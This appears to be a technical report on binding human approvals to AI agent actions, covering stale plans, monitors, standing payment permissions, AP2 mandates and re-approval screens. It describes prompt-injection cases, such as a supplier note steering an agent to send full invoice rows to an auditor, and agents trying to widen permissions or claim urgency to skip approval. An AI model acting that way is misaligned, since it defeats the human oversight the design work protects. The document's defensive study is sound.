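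*Mind the Gap* tested three defences: rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring data for changes, and merging two tool calls into one so that less can happen between them. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the three together reduced the rate of such faults from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Because two-thirds of the faults remained, these defences do not replace a check at the moment of action.

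A plan with several steps needs more than one check, because the facts behind the later steps may change while the earlier ones run. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller for agents recovering from an error. The controller rejects a recovery plan if conditions have changed since validation, and it checks the live state again before every step. Each plan has an ID that works only once, even if the check fails, so an agent cannot keep submitting an old plan until it passes.

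Exact version checks are less useful when the data change constantly. An agent that adjusts the number of servers to match web traffic would almost never find the traffic exactly as it was at approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026) treats this as a question of how long an approval stays valid while the system keeps changing. A short expiry or an approved range, such as "while traffic is below 10,000 visits an hour", makes more sense for this kind of system than an exact match.

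### Terraform's stale plans

Terraform, a program for setting up servers and other cloud resources, has used a form of this check for years. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the program compares the team's written description of the resources it wants with those that already exist, and lists the changes it would make. The team can save this plan, review it and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in the saved plan, without prompting for approval again.

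Terraform keeps a record of what exists, called its state. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that each snapshot of the state has a lineage, which identifies the series of snapshots it belongs to, and a serial, a number that rises with each new snapshot. A saved plan contains the lineage and serial of the snapshot it came from. Terraform does not apply the plan if either differs from the latest snapshot's.

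The check can raise false alarms. The question in that thread came from kansberry, whose team ran two automated processes on the same setup. The first changed nothing, but Terraform still rejected the second one's plan as stale. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, another user could not reopen a plan to read it while Terraform was carrying it out.

The team also can't see from the refusal what changed. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests extracting the old snapshot from the plan file, downloading the current one and comparing them by hand. A team that has to do this often may be tempted to make a new plan and approve it without looking closely.

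A more serious limit is that the serial counts only Terraform's own snapshots. If an engineer changes a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial doesn't rise, and an old plan can still pass. A new plan would compare the state with the real server, but it may not report every difference. According to IBM's support pages, Terraform 1.2 and later report outside changes only if they relate directly to something Terraform proposes to modify.

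Terraform does check some of the software around the plan. *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply* (Satish B, 2026) shows Terraform rejecting a plan because the current setup uses different external components. But HashiCorp notes that a plan file does not record the values of environment variables, settings that programs read from the computer they run on. If one of those settings affects the result, the result can differ even when the labels and the plan match.

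### Dry runs and checks on the outcome

A dry run, such as Terraform's plan, works out what an action would do without doing it. For the payment, the tool could look up supplier 31 and show the manager the account ending in 2207. For the commit, it could run the command, including the hook, in a copy of the repository and show that the result contains the scratch notes. A dry run is the only remedy in the table that can reveal the hook's effect before the developer decides.

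Some results don't exist until the action runs. Terraform marks these as "known after apply". In HashiCorp's example, they include the zone where a new server will run, so a reviewer approves the server without knowing its exact location.

A dry run also goes out of date. Monday's preview can show account 2207 correctly but won't include an edit made on Wednesday. A dry run works best with a version check, which can check on Thursday whether the conditions behind the preview still hold.

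Another option is to compare the result with what the approver agreed to. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an application lists in advance the lasting changes an operation may leave in the system. The workflow treats the operation as successful only if the actual changes match and the approval is still current and unused. In tests on 12 business tasks, the method accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each tested three times.

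This would find the extra file in the commit, and it doesn't matter whether a hook, a new program or an edited record caused the mismatch. But someone has to specify the permitted outcome correctly for each task. A rejection keeps later steps from relying on a bad result, but it may come too late to stop a bank transfer.

### Fixed copies and isolation

The runtime can avoid some changes by keeping the values the approver saw. In the supplier example, it would look up the account on Monday, put 2207 in the proposal and pay that account on Thursday without rereading the record. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) contrasts, in general terms, rereading a value that can change with keeping a protected copy of the value that passed the check.

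But the copy may be wrong by Thursday. If the supplier has really moved to a new bank, the payment goes to a closed account. A version check would have stopped the payment and given the manager a chance to find out about the change. For payments, it seems best to store the account in the proposal and also stop if the record no longer matches it.

Even after an agent reloads its data, its plan may still be based on the old data. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) deals with this problem for groups of agents that share information. Suppose the supplier grants a credit of 200 euros after the agent has calculated a payment of 4,800 euros. Reloading the record updates the agent's data but not the payment. The paper's system requests a new plan and blocks the action if a mismatch remains. The new plan would contain a different amount, so the manager would have to approve it.

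Keeping a fixed copy of what was approved is harder for programs than for payments, because one script may load many other files. According to its *Exec approvals* documentation, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, tries to tie approval of a script to one local file and refuses to run the script if that file has changed. The documentation calls this "best-effort" and warns that it doesn't account for everything a script might load.

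Isolation limits what a program can reach, whatever code it runs. If the PDF converter in the first table has no internet access, its new version cannot upload the invoice. But isolation can't separate good effects from bad ones within the permitted area. The UT Austin slides give the example of an automated grading system, where the operating system cannot check whether a grade is right. Similarly, an agent that may commit to a repository can commit the wrong file.

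### When a tool's definition changes

People usually approve a tool based on its definition, which gives its name, what it does and how to start it. If that definition changes, the old approval may cover something quite different. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), versions of Cursor before 1.3 did not require users to approve an MCP server again after its definition changed.

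The usual remedy is to store a digest of the tool's definition with the approval and ask for approval again when the current definition no longer matches the digest. As with payments, harmless corrections would cause false alarms. A runtime could treat the tool's description separately from the command that starts it, but agents read descriptions when they choose tools, so even a wording change can affect what an agent does.

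The digest also misses changes to the program behind an unchanged definition. Another company running the server can replace the program at any time without changing the name, description or arguments. For local programs, the runtime can store a digest of the program file. OpenClaw records the program's location where applicable, which would catch a program of the same name in another folder, but the location alone would not reveal an update to the program in the original folder.

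### When every step is allowed but the result is not

An agent can also make several requests that are each within its permissions but together do something the user ruled out. The simplest cases involve totals. Ten payments of 4,800 euros are each below a limit of 5,000 but total 48,000. A runtime can catch this by adding up the payments.

Problems that depend on where information came from are harder to catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Misleading text in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

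The researchers call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Binding wouldn't help with report.csv, since the agent sends the same file that the user approves.

#### How the monitor follows a file's history

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records the agent's actual tool calls and effects and ignores the agent's own account of them. It keeps a graph of which files the agent derived from others, where it copied them and who gained access. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the history of all of them:

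L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L is the set of sources in a file's history, and the formula means that L(z′) contains at least every source in the inputs' histories. This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it.

The auditor case can't be decided from history alone, because a correct file of totals also comes from the invoice rows. The monitor therefore compares how the agent produced the file with the user's instruction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, when the record is incomplete, "unknown". In the tests, an execution gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

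#### The approval screen

The proposed screen shows the user's original instruction word for word at the top. Below it is the recorded history of the file, next to a card with the exact tool, file and recipient. A short statement just above the approve and deny buttons explains that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

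Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others in a study of 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
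| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the value of organising the evidence. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so this result doesn't establish that the ledger is better than the log. The evidence that reviewers need more than a short description is much stronger, since unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the description to 32.5% with the log.

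Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as they did with the short description. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger and the log each had seven unsafe approvals out of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than an accounts department would normally see. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month may be far less attentive.

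#### The monitor as a gate

The researchers also tested the monitor without human reviewers, on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With the gate off, the Llama agent carried out forbidden effects in 52 of 120 runs with hostile content, and the Qwen agent did so in 58. With the gate on, those counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

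In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitor caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate cases. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without the links between files, it caught only 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without any record of earlier steps, it caught 16.

These are good results for a check that adds about 24 milliseconds, but the tests repeated 24 attack templates many times, and larger models may combine steps in ways the templates don't cover. A fixed set of attacks adapted to the monitor reduced its catch from 69 to 60.

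The monitor also needs a nearly complete record of what happened. When the researchers hid part of the record, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate runs because the gate blocked so many unknown cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That works only if the monitor can detect that something is missing. If a hook adds a file to a commit and the recorder captures only the commit command, the history will look complete.

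## Permission given in advance

The company pays the paper supplier every few weeks, and the manager may not want to approve each payment separately. But if she tells the agent it can make "any payment to this supplier below 5,000 euros", it can pay any account it finds under the supplier's name, several times a day, for years. A safer standing permission lets the agent decide only the details it needs to decide.

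### Six limits on one permission

On Monday 19 October, after the payment for invoice 118 has gone through, the manager signs this permission:

| Kind of limit | What she agrees to |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed fields | An ordinary transfer in euros to the supplier's account ending in 2207 |
| Bounded fields | Up to 5,000 euros per payment, and a note of up to 140 characters |
| Total budget | 8,000 euros |
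| Number of uses | Three payments |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| Named agent | The accounts agent |

A fixed field must have exactly the value the manager saw, while a bounded field can have any value within its limit. The budget and the number of uses apply to all the payments together. The agent then prepares five payments:

| Date | Payment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 November | 4,650 euros to 2207 | Pay. This leaves 3,350 euros and two uses |
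| 16 November | 1,200 euros to 6431 | Ask, because the account is fixed |
| 23 November | 3,900 euros to 2207 | Ask, because the total would reach 8,550 euros |
| 7 December | 900 euros to 2207, sent by a separate payment agent | Ask, because the permission names only the accounts agent |
| 4 January | 700 euros to 2207 | Ask, because the permission has expired |

When the manager receives the runtime's approval request, she decides on that payment alone. If she approves the 3,900 euros, the standing permission stays as it was, with 3,350 euros left.

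She can also work out in advance how much the agent could spend without asking her. With a budget B, a limit m for each payment and n uses, the most it can spend is the smaller of B and n × m. Here that is the budget of 8,000 euros, because three payments of 5,000 would exceed it. Without a budget, the maximum would be 15,000 euros, and without a limit on uses either, the agent could keep spending until the permission expired.

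The permission doesn't mention invoice numbers, though, so the agent could pay a 1,500-euro invoice twice and stay within every limit. The manager could add that the agent may pay each invoice only once, but the runtime would then need a list of paid invoices.

### Why someone has to keep a running total

A payment request contains no information about earlier payments, so a program that checks only the request cannot enforce a budget. The program also needs a record of what the agent has already spent under the permission.

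Suppose two payments of 3,000 euros arrive at once in November, when 4,650 euros has already been spent. If the runtime checks each against the old total, it calculates a new total of 7,650 both times and lets both through, but the real total is then 10,650. The runtime should therefore check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step, as it does when it marks an approval as used. If the bank rejects a payment, the runtime can release the reservation only after the bank confirms that no money has moved.

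Actions taken under separate permissions can also add up. The ASU gateway from Kodathala and colleagues keeps a second count of all actions except reads across a user's agents. By default, it requires a new approval once the agents reach five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, whatever standing permissions the user has given.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by shopping agents. Its signed permissions are called mandates. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase, and an open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found.

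Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login and payment standards, will develop the protocol further. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group. Version 0.2 was still the latest in late August 2026, and the details may well change.

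#### When the user is present

Suppose the manager wants the agent to buy 40 boxes of paper from an online shop. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the finished checkout, with its items and total.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the manager the checkout. She approves it, for example with her fingerprint.
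3. The software behind that screen signs two closed mandates, one for the shop and one for the payment. Both contain a digest of the signed checkout.
4. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the other mandate. The shop compares the digest with its current checkout, and the shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.

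This is an ordinary binding of one approval to one action, except that the seller also signs the terms.

#### When the user is absent

The manager could instead ask the agent to buy the paper when the price drops below 400 euros. The agent first states its interpretation of her request. She then approves two open mandates. One lists the acceptable shops and items, and the other limits the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them without the matching private key.

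Once the agent finds a suitable offer, the shop signs the checkout, and the agent uses its own key to sign the closed mandates, which state the exact purchase. The agent attaches the manager's open mandates, in which she has signed only the limits. The shop checks the items and whether it is itself on her list, while the credential provider and the payment network check the amount, the payee and the other payment limits.

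AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from steering a shopping agent, so it treats every language model as a possible attacker. The limits set in advance cap the harm from a bad purchase, but they don't ensure that the agent buys well.

A weakness of this division of checks is that the shop decides whether the items meet the buyer's conditions, even though it profits from the sale. If the manager later disputes the order, she can compare the signed checkout with her mandate, but by then the paper may have arrived.

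#### What happens when the purchase changes

| Change | Manager present | Manager absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The price rises from 360 to 380 euros | She has to approve the new checkout | The agent can buy, because 380 is within her limit |
| The agent picks another brand | She has to approve the new checkout | The agent can buy if that brand is on her list |
| The agent picks another shop | She has to approve that shop's checkout | The agent can buy if that shop is on her list |

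Even when the manager is absent, the agent's own signature covers only one checkout. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which connects AP2 to a wider standard for online shopping, requires the shop to confirm that the approved checkout still has the same ID, total and items. If the price rises after the agent signs, the shop rejects the purchase. The agent can sign the new price without asking the manager if it is within her limits, but it must first receive a signed receipt for the rejection, because otherwise it could buy the paper twice.

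If the new price is above the manager's limit, the check fails, the attempt ends, and the agent needs a new mandate. If a shop or credential provider cannot tell whether the purchase meets a condition, it can return a different error, and the manager may then have to approve the finished checkout herself. A shop can also require her confirmation when a request is too vague, such as one that doesn't name a specific product.

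Vague requests are a problem for any system like this. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price is easy to check, but version 0.2 has no standard limit for closeness. The mandate could list acceptable tickets by their product IDs, if the seller gives each area its own ID. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, but a party that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed.

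AP2's *Checkout Mandate* also doesn't let an agent split an open mandate's item list across several checkouts, because the agent could then place duplicate orders. If one shop has only 25 of the 40 boxes, the agent cannot buy 25 there and 15 elsewhere under the same permission.

#### Budgets and repeat purchases

AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set almost every limit in the manager's supplier permission. It can restrict payees, amounts, dates, the total budget, and how often and how many times the agent may pay. The budget rule adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under the mandate, so whoever checks it has to keep a record of earlier payments.

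Kodathala and colleagues ran the limit checks in AP2's reference code. The checks rejected every attempt to use a mandate for a different payee or currency. But two payments, each below the budget, both passed when the surrounding software did not keep a running total of the spending. A similar problem could arise if the manager allowed cards from two providers, since each provider would track only its own share of the spending unless they kept a common record.

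The specification is also unclear about units, which could lead to an expensive mistake. It defines payment amounts and the limit on a single payment in whole cents, but its example of that limit is 100.50. The example budget is 1000.00, with no indication of whether that means dollars or cents. If the manager's software writes a 5,000-euro limit as 500000 cents and another program reads that number as euros, the limit becomes a hundred times too high.

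AP2 is not yet well suited to supplier invoices. A mandate identifies the payee by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, so it wouldn't show that the supplier's account had changed from 2207 to 6431. The missing account number matters less for card payments, where the shop's processor collects the money. AP2's documentation still lists real-time bank transfers on its roadmap, and a company using them would want the mandate to restrict the account number too.

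Mandates can last a long time, so the agent's software should let the user see and manage the active ones. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time to finish the task, and the mandates in its examples last an hour. A monthly order for a year would need a year-long mandate, which the user may forget about before it expires.

### "Always allow" and "allow similar"

An "always allow" button permits very different things in different products. The table compares how four designs would respond if the user approved a payment to account 2207 and the agent then tried to pay account 6431.

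| Permission | What stays fixed | What can vary | Would it cover 6431? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's toolkit, approval extended to the run | The tool | Every argument | Yes |
| Claude Code, saved rule | The tool, and an exact command or a pattern | Anything that fits the pattern | Only if the pattern is broad enough |
| OpenClaw, "allow always" | The command's arguments and working folder | Nothing in the arguments | No |
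| ASU, "allow similar" | The tool, the session and every argument not listed in the next column | An amount up to a cap, and text up to a set length | No |

OpenClaw's rule is narrow and mostly saves the user from approving an identical command twice. ASU's rule is more useful for repeated payments, because the amount can vary. Its main principle is that recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses never vary. The gateway builds the permission from the action the user has just approved, so the agent cannot write a broader one. Each permission also has a maximum number of uses, a total limit and an expiry.

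In the formal model of ASU, every payment made under such a permission uses the same tool and recipient as the approved one, and its amount is no higher. The proof doesn't cover the free text, which could matter if the text has consequences of its own, such as a message promising the supplier a larger order.

Some work is impractical if permission given in advance must specify the recipient. An agent that answers customers' emails writes to a new address in almost every message, so it would have to ask for approval almost every time. A company might reasonably let such an agent reply to anyone who has written first, as long as it cannot attach files or promise refunds.

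AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's guidance for companies that build agents, is more flexible. It advises tying each lasting permission to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. A parameter shape might be "a payment to a listed supplier for less than 5,000 euros". That would let the agent pay any supplier on the list, which ASU would not allow. For the accounts team, it seems better to limit the permission to one resource, the supplier's account.

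AWS also says riskier operations should either not qualify for lasting permission or require the user to reconfirm it at regular intervals. It puts financial transactions in the riskier group, so the manager might have to renew her permission every month. She should be able to review and withdraw it at any time. AWS advises against ever approving all future operations of one type without limits on their parameters, because that removes all human oversight of them.

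An approver who grants a standing permission has to use her judgement then, since she won't see the later actions, so a careless click does more harm. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tries to extend a permission to a new recipient, with 20 trials for each combination of approver and system. For a fairly attentive approver, offering "allow similar" cut the agent's success rate from 20% to 0%. For one who often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses. Both approvers were programs with error rates the researchers chose, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. But it makes sense that broad permissions suit careful approvers better than hurried ones.

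### Approving a plan

A plan is harder to limit than a payment because it contains different kinds of action. On a Monday, the manager might approve this plan: "Match this week's invoices to our orders, then pay the ones that match." The agent cannot list the payments yet, but the plan can still restrict them to suppliers on file and their recorded accounts, cap the total at 20,000 euros, and set a Friday deadline.

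Things will go differently from what anyone expected, and the manager doesn't want to hear about all of it. One reasonable way to divide the departures would be:

| What happens | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- |
| It reads the invoices in a different order | Continue |
| A download fails | Try again |
| An invoice doesn't match its order | Leave it unpaid and tell her |
| There are 14 invoices instead of the usual nine | Continue while the total is within 20,000 euros |
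| An invoice would match if the agent corrected the order | Ask, because the plan doesn't include editing orders |
| A supplier isn't on file | Ask before paying it |
| The order system is down, so the agent cannot match anything | Ask before paying anything |

In general, the agent can choose the order of harmless steps, repeat them or pay fewer invoices. It needs a new decision before it reaches a new recipient, causes a new kind of effect or exceeds a limit. The same considerations determine whether a change to a single payment is material.

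Skipping a step can make a plan less safe, as the last row shows. If the agent skips the matching and goes straight to the payments, it drops the check that made the manager comfortable with the plan. A plan should therefore mark the checks that the agent may not skip.

Part of a plan can continue while the plan is reopened for approval. If one supplier isn't on file, the agent can pay the others while it waits for an answer. If it finds that someone has been editing the order records, it should stop every payment, because the whole plan depends on those records. The person who writes the plan can specify which steps depend on which facts, though few people will do that for a routine task.

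A second approval can also follow approval of the plan. The manager could approve the outline on Monday and the finished list of payments, with exact amounts and accounts, on Thursday. She would then make two decisions that week instead of one for each invoice.

### The FDA's plans for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it on new images. If retraining could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness, the company would normally have to submit the change to the FDA for review. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan for a device. The company can then make the changes in that plan without another submission.

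The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the company to test each one.
- A protocol for making and testing them, including the data the company will use and the results a new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks.

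If the retrained software misses its targets, the company cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan follows the normal rules. The company also generally needs a new review to alter the plan itself.

Most permissions for agents lack a protocol like this. The manager's supplier permission specifies which values are acceptable, whereas an FDA plan also sets out how to check whether a new version is acceptable. She could do the same for the account number by letting the agent pay a new account without asking her if a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file and the bank's name check has matched. With those checks fixed in advance, the agent could act on real changes of bank that ASU would send back to her. However, this is only as reliable as the phone call, and the agent must not be able to record the call as done.

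The comparison is limited because FDA reviewers study a plan closely before they authorise it, whereas a manager may spend ten seconds on a permission. The company can also test a new version on old X-rays before any patient depends on it, but nobody can test a bank transfer on old invoices. The FDA's example therefore supports detailed permission for a few well-understood changes much more than it supports a quick click on "always allow".

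### Whether subagents inherit a permission

When the payment agent tried to send 900 euros on 7 December, the runtime asked the manager for approval only because that agent was the sender. She might find that annoying, since the account, the amount and the budget were all fine, and she probably has no opinion on which software contacts the bank.

The main argument for letting subagents inherit an approval is that agents often divide a task among subagents, and an approval that stops working at each handoff would interrupt the user for reasons she doesn't care about. It can also stop the work altogether, as in Wang's live tests of the approval token. A ban on inheritance could also lead developers to build one agent that can do everything, which is usually less safe than giving each subagent only the tools it needs.

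The argument against letting subagents inherit the user's approval is that each works from its own instructions and documents. A subagent may have misunderstood the task, or picked up a false account number that the main agent never saw. The user chose to give one agent some discretion and may not know that the others exist. Wang's tests of Claude Code suggest that subagents already inherit approvals without the user deciding that they should.

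AP2 is stricter for now. It ties an open mandate to one agent's key, and its current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate to another agent, although it describes this as possible in principle.

The more a permission leaves open, the more it matters which agent inherits it. If the manager has approved a payment of exactly 900 euros to account 2207, any agent that uses the approval can make only that payment, and only once. If she has approved "whatever the agent needs to finish the accounts", the result depends heavily on the judgement of the agent that uses the approval. An exact approval can safely pass to a subagent, but a broad one should pass only in a narrower form.

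Tallam's rule that authority shrinks at each handoff is a good basis for this, but the budget needs extra care. After the payment on 2 November, the accounts agent has 3,350 euros left. If it gives three subagents a full copy of its permission, they could spend 10,050 euros between them. The shares it hands out must instead add up to no more than what is left:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ R

Here R is the remaining budget and b₁ to bₖ are the subagents' shares. If the accounts agent gives the payment agent 900 euros and one use, it keeps 2,450 euros and one use. The payment on 7 December could then go ahead without a request for approval, and the record would show which agent made it.

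### Whether later sessions inherit it

A session often ends for reasons unrelated to the user's wishes, such as a crash or a closed laptop. A developer who lets an agent run the project's tests on Monday will probably want to allow it on Tuesday too. Some permissions are useless unless they outlast the session. An agent waiting for the price of paper to drop below 400 euros may wait for weeks, and AP2 lets the user leave as soon as she has signed.

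But a new session may have a different purpose. The manager might let the agent email files to the auditor while they prepare the annual accounts. In the next session she asks it to sort the staff's salary records, and the old permission still lets it send files to the auditor. She still approves of emailing files for the accounts, but she never considered whether the agent should be able to do so while working on salary records.

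ASU avoids this by limiting every "allow similar" permission to one session. Claude Code's saved rules carry over to later sessions, as Wang's tests confirmed. Neither approach seems right for every case. A low-risk permission, such as running tests in one project folder, can reasonably last until the user removes it. A permission to pay or to send files should end with the session unless the user has chosen a later end date. When a new session starts, the runtime could list the permissions still active, so that the manager can remove the auditor's permission before the agent opens the salary records.

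## Asking again: what the approver sees and what it costs

On Wednesday 14 October, the agent replaces account 2207 with account 6431 in the pending payment, so the runtime must ask the manager to decide again. Her new decision is worth little if she can't see what changed, or if she has answered so many requests that she no longer reads them.

### From the mismatch to a new decision

The procedure has five states:

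1. **Mismatch found.** The runtime compares the pending payment with the approved one and finds a different account.
2. **Execution stopped.** It holds the payment and every step that depends on it.
3. **Old approval void.** It cancels Monday's approval.
4. **New proposal shown.** The manager sees the new payment beside the one she approved.
5. **Decision.** She approves the new payment, edits it or refuses it, or the request times out.

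The runtime should make the comparison as soon as the agent changes the payment, and again just before paying. If it waits until Thursday, the manager may have only minutes to phone the supplier.

It should also cancel the old approval before it asks for a new one. Otherwise, if she approves the payment to 6431, there will be two valid approvals for invoice 118, and the agent could pay both accounts. But if she refuses the new payment, the agent can't pay 2207 either, so the screen should let her approve the original payment again as a separate choice.

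For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. They recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If the manager thinks the letter is a forgery, she will want to refuse every payment to 6431, but if she only dislikes the date, the agent can propose another one.

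#### Half-finished work

Suppose the agent is working through a batch of 14 invoices and has paid six when it finds a new account on the seventh. It can hold that payment and continue with the rest, as long as nothing casts doubt on them. But if it has just paid the sixth invoice and not yet recorded the payment, it should do so before stopping. Otherwise the invoice would look unpaid and someone might pay it again. The developer therefore has to mark the points where the agent can safely stop.

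The agent shouldn't automatically undo completed steps. Recalling six payments is a new action with its own consequences, and the manager never approved it. The request should list which payments have gone out, which are waiting, and which she can still cancel.

#### Silence and emergencies

If the manager doesn't answer, the runtime should not pay. She may be on holiday, and her silence doesn't show that she saw the request. The runtime can send one reminder and then pass the request to a deputy the company has authorised to decide. Invoice 118 isn't due until 30 October, so the company can let Thursday's request expire without paying late.

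Waiting for an answer can do damage, for example when a disk is failing or an intruder is copying files. The company can decide in advance which protective steps an agent may take without an answer, such as pausing a job or making a backup, and require it to report them immediately. These steps should be easy to reverse. Where possible, a separate program should check that the emergency is real, because otherwise an agent could avoid any approval by calling its task urgent. A letter saying that the supplier must be paid today is a reason to check more carefully rather than act without approval, because fraudsters often write such letters.

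#### When the approver edits the action

When an approver edits a payment, her edit counts as her approval of the change, but the runtime should still check the edited payment and show her the final version before she confirms it. If she raises the amount to 5,100 euros and the company requires two managers to approve payments above 5,000, the edited payment needs a second manager's approval. If another manager had already approved the unedited version, that approval lapses.

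The runtime also has to tell the agent about the edit. An agent that still expects to pay 4,800 euros may treat the difference as a mistake and try to correct it.

### A notice for the changed account

The manager's screen might look like this, with the account numbers shortened:

```
THIS PAYMENT CHANGED AFTER YOU APPROVED IT

                You approved       Now proposed
                12 October         14 October
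CHANGED
Account         ...2207            ...6431
                                   First payment to this account

NOT CHANGED
Payee           Paper supplier
Amount          4,800.00 EUR
Invoice         118
Payment date    15 October 2026

Your earlier approval no longer applies. Nothing has been paid.
If nobody answers by 14:00 on 15 October, nothing will be paid.

[Refuse]  [Edit]  [Pay 2207 as before]  [Pay 6431]

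Agent's explanation (not checked)  [Show]
```

The account comes first because the change to it is the reason for asking again. The other details stay on the screen because she is approving the whole payment, and she may remember that someone has already paid invoice 118. The button is labelled "Pay 6431" instead of "Continue", so the new number is in front of her when she approves.

The runtime should always compare the new proposal with the last version the manager approved. If the agent raises the amount from 4,800 to 4,900 euros, then to 5,000, then to 5,100, each draft differs from the one before by only 100 euros, but the manager needs to see the full increase of 300 euros.

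Highlighting the difference saves reading time, but it draws attention away from everything else. If the proposal uses a supplier number and someone has edited the supplier's record, the two columns will look identical unless the runtime also looks up the account. When an action is harmful because of earlier steps, the approver also needs a history of those steps, like the one on the screen that Hossain and colleagues tested.

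The agent's explanation can tell the manager that the new number came from a letter, so she knows what to check, but it might also persuade her not to check anything. Schrock's draft limits the explanation to one of six reasons for asking, such as that the action is irreversible or exceeds the agent's authority, plus up to 280 characters of the agent's own text. The approver's signature covers the explanation, so an auditor can later see what reason the agent gave. The draft does not treat the agent's claim as proof of anything.

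### Why the screen should be generated from the action

The software could ask the agent to describe the payment, or it could read the details from the stored payment that will run. If the agent writes the description, the manager is relying on an account that may be mistaken or misleading. Even an honest agent may lose track of the change and write "pay the supplier's usual account", and binding wouldn't catch the error.

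Schrock's draft therefore requires the approver's software to generate the screen from the exact action that the signature covers. The approval card in the ASU gateway from Kodathala and colleagues also follows some rules about layout:

- The title lists every recipient, account, file path and web address the action affects, and the card flags a recipient the user has never dealt with.
- Hidden characters become visible, and long values have a marked control for showing the rest.
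- Names that the agent chose for its arguments appear in a separate part of the card, so they can't pass for the gateway's own labels.
- The agent's explanation is collapsed and labelled as untrusted.

The page also never redraws a card while someone is reading it. This matters especially for re-approval, because a second change could otherwise alter the card just as the manager is about to press the button.

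#### Fifteen models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models from nine companies, each acting as the approver. They wrote 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked a little suspicious. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the generated card with the agent's explanation, and the generated card alone. Four runs per model gave 6,120 decisions in total.

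| | Agent's description alone | Generated card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |
| Lowest and highest model | 0% and 0% | 0% and 39% |

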